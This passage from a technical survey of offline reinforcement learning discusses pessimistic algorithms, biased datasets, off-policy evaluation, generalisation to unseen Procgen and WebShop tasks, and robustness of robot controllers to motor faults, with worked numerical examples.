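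The effect was even stranger on data from a random policy, which fell after 22 steps on average. ATAC lasted 79 steps with the true reward and 959 with the negative one. Its score with the negative reward was only 30.5, roughly what an agent would earn by standing still, since Hopper's reward includes a fixed bonus for every step the agent stays up. The negative reward therefore still had an effect, as it penalised forward movement and the agent seems to have found a way to stay up without moving forward.

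Li and colleagues also tested 15 robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pushing a button. Each dataset had 10 runs from a program written for the task and 100 runs from the same program with heavy noise added. At inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% of the time with the false ones, while imitation succeeded 58% of the time. On other tasks, the false rewards lowered ATAC's success rate. At inserting an object by hand, for example, it fell from 80% to 36% with zero rewards.

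The other algorithms gave less consistent results. CQL scored 81.4 on the Walker2d data with the true reward, but only 2.0 with zero rewards. Before training on false rewards, however, Li and colleagues had removed the steps in which the robot fell. When they removed those steps and kept the true reward, CQL scored 2.1. Removing the steps was therefore enough to produce the collapse, so the low score with zero rewards doesn't show that CQL needs the right reward. ATAC scored 86.4 in the same test, almost exactly its score on the full data.

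An algorithm can be insensitive to rewards without being pessimistic. The decision transformer, which predicts the next action from past steps and a target return, has no pessimistic component, yet it scored between 62 and 64 on the first Hopper dataset whichever reward was used. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because it does not explicitly maximise returns.

### Pessimism and biased data

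Li and colleagues attribute the good results to two factors. The first is a "survival instinct", their term for a pessimistic algorithm's tendency to favour policies that stay within the data over the long run. The algorithm has this tendency because it assigns a low value to anything outside the data.

Suppose the algorithm values leaving the data at −200, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and γ is 0.99. If all the rewards are zero, a policy that stays within the data forever is worth 0, and one that leaves after 10 steps is worth −200 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −181. Staying is better, even though both policies earn the same rewards. If every step instead earns −1, staying forever is worth −100 and leaving after 10 steps is worth about −190. Staying is still better, because the penalty for leaving is worse than the worst possible run of rewards. ATAC's settings allowed estimates to fall to twice the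 worst possible return.

Pessimism assigns a low value to states from which the recordings do not continue. The Bellman update passes that low value back to earlier actions, so the policy learns to avoid the ones that lead to those states. Imitation lacks this protection because it only chooses a familiar action at each step, and a familiar action may still lead to such a state.

The second ingredient is a bias in how people collect data. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so the long recordings mostly show good behaviour. In the partly trained policy's dataset, a run's score is almost proportional to its length. A policy that stays within these data for as long as possible must therefore keep hopping. Expert data have a similar bias, because if every recorded action is good, a policy can stay within the data only by acting well.

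HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. The dataset in the table's last row contains both mediocre and expert running, and an agent can stay within the data by doing either. Only the reward distinguishes the two, and ATAC did worse than imitation with a false reward. The third row falls in between, because a dataset with many policies contains more ways to stay up, some better than others. Broader coverage can therefore make an agent more dependent on a correct reward, although it also raises the best performance the agent could reach.

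Li and colleagues partly created the bias in the robot arm tasks. They changed the environment so that an episode ended when the arm reached its goal, and they marked that ending as a success that lasts forever. Failed episodes stopped after 500 steps without that mark. Without this change, all episodes would have had the same length, and they acknowledge that the data would generally not have had the bias.

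Li and colleagues proved that training on a false reward with enough data and enough pessimism leads to a nearly optimal policy if every policy that stays within the data and does well by the false reward also does well by the true one. The proof does not account for the difficulty of finding such a policy with a neural network.

An agent's good behaviour may therefore come from its dataset rather than its stated reward, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that an algorithm is good at maximising reward. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on false rewards to see how much of its score remains. With false rewards, ATAC loses none of its score on the first Hopper dataset and about half on the HalfCheetah dataset.

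The bias toward actions in the dataset can also produce behavior the designer doesn't want. If hospital records show doctors consistently undertreating one group of patients, pessimistic training strongly favors a policy that continues to undertreat them, and correcting the rewards may not change this. An attacker who can alter the dataset can use the same bias to influence the policy.

Li and colleagues tried to use the effect for safety by deleting every unsafe step from the data before training. The algorithm ATAC kept its safety costs within the limit on nine of 16 simulated navigation tasks. It did worst on the tasks that involved driving in circles, where its costs were about three to six times the limit. Deleting unsafe steps helps only if some safe policy can stay within the remaining data and the algorithm can find it.

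The experiments also don't show whether pessimistic agents can cope with changes to the robot, the floor or the sensors, because none of these changed. Although the agents trained without the true reward, the researchers used it to choose how pessimistic each agent should be, which someone without a correct reward could not do. For most of the algorithms, they tried up to four settings, kept the one with the best true score, and then tested it with new random seeds.

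### How much pessimism is enough

When Li and colleagues tuned CQL with the true reward, the best value of α was 0.1 on one HalfCheetah dataset and 100 on another. The datasets had the same physics and reward and differed only in the recorded behaviour. Li and colleagues compared settings with only two random seeds, so some of this thousandfold gap may be noise.

Some results favour more conservatism and others favour less. In experiments with two simulated robot hands, *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* found that TD3+BC did better with a weight of 0.2 on the value term than with the standard 2.5. The lower weight keeps the policy closer to the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues for less pessimism. It reports that CQL's performance on mixtures of random and expert data fell as the share of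 random data rose. The penalty of 1/p − 1 may explain this. If expert actions make up half the records in a state, the penalty for always taking them is 1, but if they make up a tenth, it is 9. CQL then discourages the best behaviour because it is rare. The paper proposes an adjustable limit on how far the policy may depart from the data.

More recent work describes the same trade-off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TD3+BC as a strong baseline and uses it to teach the central problem of offline learning, how to improve on the recorded behaviour without moving too far from it. *Expert or not?* (2025) points out that datasets often mix expert behaviour with actions irrelevant to the task. Imitation can do poorly on such data, while offline reinforcement learning can combine the useful parts of several mediocre runs. How closely a policy should follow its data therefore depends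 on how good the data are, which the designer may not know.

Better value estimates would not prevent every failure. In the Atari experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues, passive agents failed even when their training targets came from the active agent's networks. In the robot arm tasks, plain imitation succeeded at picking objects from a bin 72% of the time, compared with 41% for ATAC with the true reward. Li and colleagues suggest overfitting or the difficulty of optimising over long tasks as possible reasons. Value learning still limits performance in some tasks, but a policy can also fail because it generalises badly to states it did not see in training, and lowering the value estimates for unlogged actions does not directly fix that.

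### Judging a policy before deployment

To choose the right amount of pessimism, a designer needs to know how well each candidate policy would perform. In a simulator, the designer can run each one. A hospital comparing treatment policies has to estimate their performance from existing records, which is called off-policy evaluation.

The classic method is importance sampling, which reweights the logged episodes to make them representative of the new policy. Each step has a ratio, which is the probability that the new policy would take the logged action divided by the probability that the behaviour policy would take it. The episode's weight is the product of these ratios, so an episode that the new policy is twice as likely to produce counts double.

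Multiplying the ratios across steps causes a problem. Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin at every step, and the new policy always takes the first. Each time the log contains the first action, the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. A 20-step episode that contains only the first action therefore gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, while an episode that contains the second action at any step gets a weight of 0.

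About one episode in a million will match. With 10,000 logged episodes, there is a 99% chance that none do, and the estimated return is then 0. If one does match, the estimate is about 105 times the return of that episode. The method is correct on average over many datasets, but a designer has only one dataset, and the estimate from it will almost certainly be far off. Real policies usually differ less at each step, but tasks are often much longer than 20 steps.

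Newer methods estimate how much more often the new policy would visit each state than the policy that collected the data, instead of multiplying ratios along whole episodes. The estimates from these methods usually vary less but have some bias, according to Kumar and colleagues. The methods also rely on updates similar to Bellman updates, so errors for unlogged actions can affect them too.

CQL's value estimates are another option. Kumar and colleagues found that these estimates were below the actual returns on three tasks, while BEAR and methods based on groups of Q-networks tended to overestimate. A lower bound can help a cautious designer decide whether a policy is good enough to try. It is less useful for choosing between policies, since the better policy may have the smaller bound, as policy B did.

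The bound also applies only to the reward in the dataset. If those rewards are all zero, the agent's true return by that measure is zero, however well it controls the robot. A designer could not then use value estimates alone to distinguish a Hopper that stays up for 1,000 steps from one that falls immediately. And because all these methods use logged data, even an accurate estimate describes only how the policy would perform in the environment where the data was collected.

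## Offline-trained agents in levels and tasks they have not seen

The offline agents in the last two sections worked in the environment that produced their data. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained agents on recordings from a limited set of game levels and shopping instructions, then tested them on new ones. The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's score on the training levels and its score on new levels.

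On new game levels, all six offline methods tested did worse on average than an agent trained online. Behavioural cloning, the plain imitation described in earlier sections, was generally the best of the six. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls generalisation to unseen states the main bottleneck for current offline methods.

### Two hundred levels of each game

Procgen is a set of 16 two-dimensional video games in which a program generates each level from a number. Levels of the same game differ in layout, appearance and the placement of moving objects, but the reward stays the same. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and chooses among at most 15 actions.

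For each game, Mediratta and colleagues trained an agent online for 25 million steps on levels 0 to 199 with PPO, a standard algorithm. They then recorded 1 million steps of the finished agent playing those same levels as an "expert" dataset. They also built a "mixed" dataset of the same size, with half the steps from the finished agent and half from an earlier version that scored half as well. They chose each method's settings on another 50 levels and ran the final test on 100 levels that no agent had seen.

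The six methods were cloning, BCQ, CQL, IQL, the decision transformer and a transformer version of cloning. The two transformers choose each action based on a short history of steps, while the other four use only the current image. The table gives average scores for five of the games after training on expert data. Each cell lists the score on the training levels first, then the score on new ones.

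| Game | Average in the data | Cloning | CQL | IQL | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.5 | 12.4 → 7.9 | 7.0 → 2.2 | 8.5 → 1.7 | 11.4 → 1.5 |
| Maze | 9.2 | 9.0 → 4.5 | 7.3 → 3.0 | 7.5 → 2.7 | 8.7 → 3.9 |
| Climber | 8.5 | 8.3 → 4.9 | 1.9 → 1.0 | 5.2 → 2.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| Bossfight | 8.1 | 7.2 → 5.9 | 8.6 → 8.1 | 8.5 → 7.6 | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| Starpilot | 27.7 | 20.9 → 17.7 | 26.4 → 22.4 | 24.1 → 22.9 | 14.4 → 10.7 |

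Every method in the table lost points on new levels, but the change of level explains this loss better than it explains the differences between methods. In Miner, CQL was 5.6 points behind cloning on new levels and was already 5.4 points behind on its training levels. In Climber, CQL lost less than one point on new levels because it had hardly learned the game. Mediratta and colleagues note that agents in Procgen usually learn too little from their training levels, and that methods with better training scores tend to have better test scores.

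In Miner, by contrast, the decision transformer scored only one point below behavioral cloning on the training levels but more than six points below it on new ones, so most of its deficit on the new levels came from the change in levels.

Cloning's lead is also an average over very different games. In Bigfish, Bossfight, Fruitbot and Starpilot, at least one of BCQ, CQL and IQL beat it on new levels, whether trained on expert or mixed data. Cloning's average lead on the mixed data is still surprising, because mediocre data should favour methods that use rewards to tell good actions from bad. In Miner, cloning scored 6.6 on new levels after training on mixed data, while CQL scored 0.4 and IQL 0.8.

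To check their implementations of the algorithms, Mediratta and colleagues also trained and tested agents on a single level. With mixed data, the offline reinforcement learning methods matched or beat cloning on most games, as is usual, and with expert data many agents reached the maximum score. The methods therefore struggled when they had to learn many levels at once. The comparison is imperfect because each single-level dataset held 100,000 recorded runs, while the main datasets averaged 5,000 steps per level.

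### The comparison with online learning

The PPO agent had trained on the same 200 levels as the offline agents, but it did better on new levels than they did on average. In more than half of the games, none of the offline reinforcement learning methods reached the PPO agent's score.

The researchers attribute PPO's advantage to the wider range of situations that an agent meets while it is still learning. PPO also had more experience, with 25 million steps compared with 1 million for the offline agents, but when the researchers enlarged the expert dataset to 10 million steps, the offline agents improved only slightly.

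A lack of mistakes in the training data does not fully explain the gap. Mediratta and colleagues also trained the offline methods on samples of 1 million to 10 million steps from PPO's full training history, which includes its early mistakes. All the methods did badly, even on the training levels. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that a sparse sample of that history leaves too much uncovered. Earlier experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that an agent may also learn less from another agent's mistakes than from its own.

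### Shopping instructions

WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. The agent reads an instruction, such as a request for white waterproof Bluetooth speakers under 50 dollars, then clicks through pages to choose, customise and buy an item. The site works the same way every time, but each instruction changes what earns a reward. A separate language model wrote the search queries, so the test covered only the agent's choices after the search.

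The training data came from 398 human shopping sessions, and the test used 500 new instructions. Cloning had a higher average score than BCQ and CQL on both the training and the new instructions. BCQ bought exactly the right item slightly more often on the training instructions, apparently because it pressed "buy" only when an item matched well, while cloning got partial credit for near misses. On the new instructions, cloning bought exactly the right item most often.

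Cloning's scores on old and new instructions were fairly close. With longer training, all three methods did much better on the old instructions and worse on the new ones. The test was also mild because it did not hold out whole product categories, so an agent that had learned to buy speakers might be asked to buy different speakers.

### More data and more varied data

Mediratta and colleagues varied the amount and the variety of the Procgen data separately. They first kept the number of levels at 200 and raised the number of recorded steps from 1 million to 5 million and then 10 million. Scores rose slightly on both the training levels and new levels, and the gap between the two stayed about the same.

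The next experiment kept the dataset at 1 million steps and raised the number of training levels in stages from 200 to 100,000. The average number of steps per level was 5,000 with 200 levels and 100 with 10,000 levels. As the number of levels rose, scores on the training levels barely changed, but scores on new levels rose substantially for all six methods.

Some of the benefit of more levels could come from the agent that was recorded. For each number of levels, the researchers trained a new PPO agent on those levels and recorded its play. The recordings with more levels therefore came from an agent that had itself learned from more levels, and it may have played in a way that is easier to transfer. Recording the same agent on different numbers of levels could separate the two effects.

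In WebShop, scores rose considerably up to 500 sessions and then levelled off, even with 10,000 sessions. Each additional session usually brought a new instruction, so these results cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data.

When varied data is expensive or impossible to collect, one alternative is to generate it. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains a world model (a learned simulator) on the offline data, then trains the agent in the simulated scenarios from which the agent can learn most. The paper reports better results than existing offline methods on new levels of seven Procgen games, with three random seeds.

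### Whether conservatism is to blame

Mediratta and colleagues believe that offline reinforcement learning performs worse than cloning because it avoids actions missing from the training data. Almost every state in a new level is unfamiliar, and they suggest that agents trained to avoid such actions fall back on poor default behaviour. Cloning has no such constraint and copies what the expert did in the most similar training state.

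They offer this as an opinion and did not test it, for example by training CQL with several penalties and comparing the scores on new levels. Cloning stays closer to the recorded actions than any of the other methods, and BCQ becomes cloning when its restriction is as tight as possible. If staying close to the data were harmful in itself, cloning should have done worst, but it did not. The harm would have to come from the way methods such as CQL and BCQ combine caution with value estimates.

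Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a different explanation. They point out that the recordings come from many environments, but the learner usually pools them without labels identifying the environment. They prove that the pooled data look exactly like data from one "average" environment, which may not resemble any of the real ones. An ordinary offline learner then finds the best policy for this average environment rather than for the real ones.

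Their example has two equally likely environments, V and W, and three actions. The recordings contain the first action only in V and the third only in W, and each earns 1 there. The second action appears only in V, rarely, and earns 0, so it looks like the worst choice in the pooled data. But the first and third actions each lose 1 in the other environment, so an agent that cannot tell the environments apart averages 0 with either action. The second action would earn 1 in W, so it averages 0.5 and is the best choice.

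Wang and colleagues argue that cloning avoids this problem because it converges to the teacher's policy, whatever the environment. Their example does not quite support that, because a clone would copy the first action about half the time and the third the other half, and would also average 0. The argument works better for Procgen, where one teacher played all the levels and the image usually gives some indication of the level. For the same reason, though, the recordings in Procgen are less thoroughly mixed than those in the example.

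Their remedy is to keep the labels. The learner estimates each policy's value separately in every recorded environment, with a pessimistic penalty in each, and looks for a policy that does well on average. Leaving out constants, the shortfall from the best such policy is at most

√(log N / n) + average uncertainty within the environments

where *n* is the number of environments in the data and N measures how many different policies the learner has to choose from. Going from 200 levels to 800 halves the first term. More recordings of the same 200 levels leave it unchanged and can only reduce the second. This fits the finding that variety helped more than volume, although the bound applies to Wang's algorithms, and Mediratta and colleagues did not test those.

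### Even and uneven pessimism

*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that the structure of an agent's pessimism matters more for generalisation than the amount. It disputes the idea that too much pessimism prevents generalisation, arguing that a pessimistic agent can generalise perfectly if it is pessimistic in the same way about situations that are really the same.

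The main example is Rotational Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene changes the agent's observations, but the same joint torques still bring the hand to the centre, so the task is symmetric under rotation. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart. The test places the shoulder at positions all around the circle.

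Suppose the arm can reach the centre equally well by swinging clockwise or anticlockwise, each worth 10, while waiting is worth only 8. The table compares two kinds of pessimism. For simplicity, its last row assumes that halfway between two training positions, the network averages what it learned at each.

| Value estimates | Clockwise | Anticlockwise | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values, any position | 10 | 10 | 8 |
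| Even pessimism, any position | −90 | −90 | −92 |
| Uneven pessimism at 0° | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Uneven pessimism at 90° | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Uneven pessimism at 45° | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The even estimates are wrong by 100, but the estimate for swinging is always higher than the one for waiting, so the agent acts correctly everywhere. The uneven estimates are wrong by at most 10. With them, the agent chooses correctly at both training positions but wrongly waits at 45 degrees.

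Uneven pessimism can easily arise from the data. If the recordings at 0 degrees contain only clockwise swings and those at 90 degrees only anticlockwise ones, an algorithm such as CQL lowers the value estimate for the missing swing at each position. The agent then fails between the training positions, even though the dataset contains a good action at each of them.

Weltevrede and colleagues prove two theorems about a network that learns to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. Both theorems assume that choosing the action with the highest of these values is optimal in every training situation.

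According to the first theorem, if the values respect the symmetry among the training situations, the agent also acts optimally in the test situations with high probability, however large the pessimism is. This requires the value of the best correct action to exceed that of the best incorrect one by at least a margin that depends on the network and the training states but not on the pessimism. In the table, the even estimates have a margin of 2, and would still have it if the pessimism were 1,000 instead of 100.

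The second theorem is that, in some problems, a slightly pessimistic set of values is certain to fail at test while a far more pessimistic set is certain to succeed, even though both are perfect in training. The slightly pessimistic values fail because they violate the symmetry. The theorem establishes only that such cases exist, not how often an actual offline algorithm produces one.

### The Rotational Reacher test

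Weltevrede and colleagues tested whether the theorems hold for networks of ordinary size by training such networks on symmetric and asymmetric values for the arm. They varied the largest amount of pessimism from 0.01 to 10 and ran each experiment with 50 random seeds. The best possible return is about 1.

| Largest pessimism | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, test | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, test |
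|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The row for a pessimism of 1 gives the cleanest comparison, because both networks were perfect in training but one scored 0.99 in new positions and the other 0.68. Less pessimism is not always better, since the symmetric network with a pessimism of 10 outscored the asymmetric one with a pessimism of 0.1. In the last row, the asymmetric network had already failed in training, so its low test score is not just a failure to generalise.

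Symmetric values did worst when the pessimism was smallest. This may be because very mild pessimism left only a small margin, in the sense of the first theorem, between the correct action's value and the others.

The researchers supplied the values in these experiments, but a real offline learner has to estimate them from data that may be unbalanced. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore also trained IQL on recordings from a single shoulder position and compared ways of teaching it the symmetry.

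The usual method is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the recorded observations to the training data and treats them as recordings. Here the copies showed the arm rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The alternative, a consistency loss, trains the agent only on the original recordings but adds a penalty when its output for an observation differs from its output for the rotated copy. If the penalty is the squared difference, and the policy chooses a force of 0.8 for the original and 0.2 for the copy, the penalty is 0.36, whether or not 0.8 was the right force.

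| Source of the data | No augmentation | Ordinary augmentation | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

These are average test returns over 20 random seeds. The consistency loss helped most when the data were poor. A version that compared the network's internal representations instead of its outputs did no better than ordinary augmentation on mixed and suboptimal data, since the final layer could still produce different outputs for the two observations. The reported results for CQL are similar.

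### How far the symmetry argument reaches

The theorems assume infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyse than real ones. The experiments suggest that this assumption is not essential, at least for the arm.

The assumption of perfect behaviour in training matters more for Procgen. It lets Weltevrede and colleagues study generalisation by itself, but CQL scored 1.9 on Climber's training levels, where its teacher scored 8.5. Much of CQL's deficit comes from how little it learned on the training levels, which the theorems don't explain. The theorems show that heavy pessimism need not prevent generalisation, but they don't show that pessimism was harmless in Procgen.

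The method also requires the designer to know the symmetry in advance. The symmetry is obvious for an arm on a circle, but no simple transformation turns one level of Miner into another, because their layouts differ. Weltevrede and colleagues tested only one environment and two algorithms, and say it is still unclear whether the results hold for other kinds of alteration, such as added noise.

Finally, the training and test situations come from the same distribution. This is also true of Procgen, where one program generates all the levels and researchers pick the test levels at random. The score on new levels is therefore an average over typical new levels. Wang and colleagues explicitly distinguish their goal, a policy that does well in the average environment, from that of robust reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that does well in the worst one. An agent that fails on 5%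 of levels has a good average, but an attacker who could choose the level would choose one where the agent fails.

### Policies that go on learning

The agents so far had to do well in a new level without further learning. In the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) question this goal. They argue, without reporting experiments, that if a policy will continue to improve after deployment, offline training should produce an "adaptive prior", a good starting point for learning from new experience.

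Such a policy needs memory, so that its choices can depend on what has happened since deployment as well as on the current state. It also needs to explore, by still sometimes trying actions whose value the data leave uncertain, and to correct itself, by changing its behaviour when one of those actions turns out badly. It can adapt by using its memory alone, by planning ahead with a learned model, or by updating its network.

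Conservative training can make it harder for an agent to discover useful actions. If it reduces the probability of choosing a useful action in some state to 1 in 10,000, the agent will have almost no chance to learn that the action is useful. At a probability of 1 in 20, it would soon find out. Ni and colleagues accept that avoiding unfamiliar actions makes sense for a policy that will never change, but they see it as a disadvantage for one that will keep learning.

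The reasoning behind this is Bayesian, and Ni and colleagues take it from Ghosh and colleagues (2021, 2022). A limited dataset usually fits several possible environments, which match on everything in the recordings and differ on the rest. Uncertainty about which environment is the real one is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more experience can reduce it, unlike the randomness of a dice roll. The learner keeps all the environments that fit and looks for the policy with the best average return over them, instead of assuming the worst about whatever is missing.

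Consider an agent that chooses among three doors, ten times in a row. In the recordings, the behaviour policy always took the middle door and earned 0.6. One of the other two doors pays 1 every time and the other pays 0, but the recordings do not show which is which. Two environments therefore fit the data, and suppose that they are equally likely:

| | Left door | Middle door | Right door |
|---|---|---|---|
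| Environment A | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Environment B | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

A pessimistic agent takes the middle door every time and earns 6. An agent that always takes the left door earns 10 in A and 0 in B, an average of 5. Among policies that ignore what has happened, always taking the middle door is best.

An agent with memory can do better by trying the left door first. That choice earns less on average than the middle door, 0.5 against 0.6, but the agent learns from it which environment it is in. If it earns 1, it must be in A, so it stays with the left door and earns 10 in total. If it earns 0, it must be in B, so it switches to the right door and earns 9 from the remaining choices. Its average total is 9.5.

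Usually one observation does not settle the matter, and the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(environment | data, experience) ∝ P(environment | data) × P(experience | environment)

If the left door gave a reward 90% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B, one reward from it would raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. A second would raise it to about 0.99.

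The best policy in this example has to depend on the agent's history. The agent faces the same three doors at both choices, but which door it should take the second time depends on what it has just earned. A policy based only on the current state cannot take those earnings into account, however accurate its value estimates are. The best policy also has to depend on history in the example by Wang and colleagues, because an agent that tried the first action once would know whether it was in V or W and could then earn 1 every time.

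Memory alone is not enough for an agent to do well on new Procgen levels. The two transformers could both see their recent steps, but in Miner they scored about 1.5 on new levels, compared with 7.9 for cloning without memory. Ni and colleagues note that policies of this type use their history but mostly stay within the behaviours in the dataset. An agent that imitates an expert who already knows the way learns little about how to find it.

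### When a first mistake costs too much

The doors favour exploration because a wrong guess costs so little. Suppose the wrong door costs an amount L the first time instead of paying 0. The exploring agent then averages

(10 + 9 − L) / 2 = 9.5 − L / 2

which is more than the middle door's 6 only if L is less than 7. If a wrong guess also ends the run, as when a car leaves the road, the average is (10 − L) / 2. That is at most 5, so exploring is worse even when L is 0. The number of choices matters too. An agent that chooses only once should take the middle door, because it has no later choices in which to use what it learns.

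In principle, the Bayesian approach accounts for all this. If the possible environments include the costly door with the right probability, the best policy on average will avoid it. But the recordings contain nothing about the left and right doors, so the value of ½ was an assumption. Exact calculation is also impossible for most real problems, so researchers usually approximate the range of possible environments with a group of learned models and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. If none of the models contains the costly door, the agent will treat exploration as safe, whereas a pessimistic agent avoids the door without having to know what is behind it.

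This is the main argument for conservatism in medicine or driving, where one early mistake may do harm that later learning cannot undo. Ni and colleagues acknowledge this safety concern, as well as the technical problem that overestimated values return once an algorithm relaxes its pessimism. They answer that long simulated runs in a learned model can limit overestimation, and that an adaptive policy can still be moderately conservative. They also argue that a static policy has its own dangers, because it cannot correct itself once it reaches a state outside its data.

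The disagreement is therefore partly about the circumstances in which the agent is used. The case for an adaptive policy is strong where mistakes do little harm and the agent gets many attempts, as in a game or on a shopping site, and weak where the agent may have only one attempt. Between these extremes, it depends on how well the agent can recognise that an unfamiliar action might be disastrous, and the data contain the least information about those actions.

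There is little experimental evidence on this question. Ni and colleagues point to earlier work in which adaptive policies beat static ones, but that work used simple problems much like the three doors. Most offline benchmarks test a finished policy in one fixed environment. Ni and colleagues name the Procgen and WebShop datasets as one of two notable exceptions, because their test conditions differ from the recorded ones, but Mediratta and colleagues measured how well agents did without further learning. Ni and colleagues propose giving an agent several episodes in each new environment and reporting its return in each episode. This would distinguish an agent that starts badly but learns quickly from one that never improves.

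## Failing motors and changed physics

New game levels changed what the agents saw but not what each button did. When a robot's motor wears down, its sensors work as before, but the agent's commands no longer produce the same forces.

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) simulated such faults on three different legged robots after offline training. Under the worst faults, the offline agents lost an average of at least 85% of their reward on every robot. Agents trained online lost about as much on one robot, but only 42% on another.

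### Disturbing the joints

The robots were Hopper, with three motors, HalfCheetah, with six, and Ant, a four-legged robot with eight. All had to move forward. Ayabe and colleagues trained BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL on D4RL's expert recordings, and trained PPO, SAC and TD3 online for comparison. In the tests, they multiplied the command to each joint by a factor of its own:

executed command = (1 + δ) × chosen command

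For Hopper and HalfCheetah, δ ranged from −0.3 to 0.3, so a motor delivered between 70% and 130% of the force the agent commanded. For Ant, the limit was ±0.5. The factors stayed fixed throughout an episode, and the agent could not observe them. For the agent, this is equivalent to a change in the physics, because the same command in the same state leads to a different next state.

In the random condition, the researchers drew each factor uniformly from its range. To find the worst combination, they used differential evolution, a search that needs only the rewards from test runs, not the policy's weights. For Hopper, the search starts with 45 random combinations and runs for 30 generations. In each generation, it makes a variant of every combination. It takes the most harmful combination so far, adds a scaled difference between two others, and replaces some of the old combination's values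 with the results. Suppose the most harmful combination has δ = −0.2 at the knee, two others have 0.10 and 0.25, and the scale is 0.6. The new value is −0.2 + 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.25) = −0.29. The variant replaces the old combination if it gives the robot an equal or lower reward.

The search tests 1,350 variants for Hopper and 3,600 for Ant, each over many episodes. An attacker would therefore need a good simulator or a lot of time with the robot. The table shows rewards averaged over the three methods in each group.

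| Robot | Training | Undisturbed | Random faults | Worst faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

The offline agents lost 28% to 36% of their reward under random faults, and the online agents lost 17% to 33%, a modest difference. The two groups differed clearly under the worst faults on HalfCheetah and Ant, but not on Hopper, where both kept about 15% of their reward. The online methods also differed greatly from one another, with PPO keeping 88% of its reward under the worst faults on HalfCheetah and SAC only 37%.

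### Whether staying close to the data was the cause

Ayabe and colleagues blame the conservatism of offline algorithms. The recordings come from a robot with working motors, so an agent that stays close to the recorded behavior never learns how to respond to a fault.

Their own next experiment complicates this. They trained the same three methods on D4RL's "medium" recordings, which come from a less well-trained policy.

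| Robot | Expert data, undisturbed | Expert data, worst faults | Medium data, undisturbed | Medium data, worst faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,533 | 376 | 1,733 | 649 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,814 | 595 | 5,536 | 3,281 |
| Ant | 4,467 | −1,280 | 3,980 | 1,711 |

With medium data, the offline agents kept 59% of their reward on HalfCheetah, about the same as the online agents, and on Ant they outscored the online agents under the worst faults. The algorithms were just as conservative as before, and the medium data contains no faulty motors either. The collapse therefore depends on which data the agent stays close to, not only on the fact that it stays close.

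Ayabe and colleagues attribute the improvement to coverage. When they sorted the recorded states and actions into 100 clusters, the medium data were spread more evenly across them than the expert data on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper, where the improvement was smallest, the two datasets were spread almost identically.

Speed is another possible reason. The medium-trained HalfCheetah agents earned only half as much as the expert-trained ones when undisturbed, and a slower gait may tolerate a weak motor better. The same could be true of the online HalfCheetah agents, which were also slower than the expert-trained ones. But speed is unlikely to explain the result on Ant, where the medium-trained agents did almost as well as the expert-trained ones on a healthy robot and far better on a faulty one. Running the same attack on the expert that made the recordings would help show whether offline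 learning caused the fragility. If the expert also collapsed, the offline agents would have inherited their fragile gait from it.

The researchers also tried adding faults to the training data by multiplying the actions in the expert recordings by random or worst-case factors. Training new agents on the randomly altered data made little difference to robustness. Training them on the worst-case data severely hurt performance even on robots without faults, with HalfCheetah's average score falling from 10,814 to 857.

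This result provides little evidence on whether better data would help, because the researchers changed the actions but kept the recorded rewards and next states. Suppose a command of 1.0 had moved a leg by 5 centimetres. The altered record might show a command of 0.7 producing the same 5 centimetres, which is false for both a healthy motor and a weak one. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to record a robot coping with real faults and train offline on those recordings.

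### Fine-tuning with faults

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) followed up with *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, in which the offline agent continues learning on a simulated robot with faulty motors. They argue that conservative offline learning and robustness to action disturbances are incompatible. Their narrower formal claim is that if coping with a fault requires actions far from the recorded ones, a method that forbids such actions can't generally learn to cope. They accept that an offline agent could become robust if its data contained the necessary actions.

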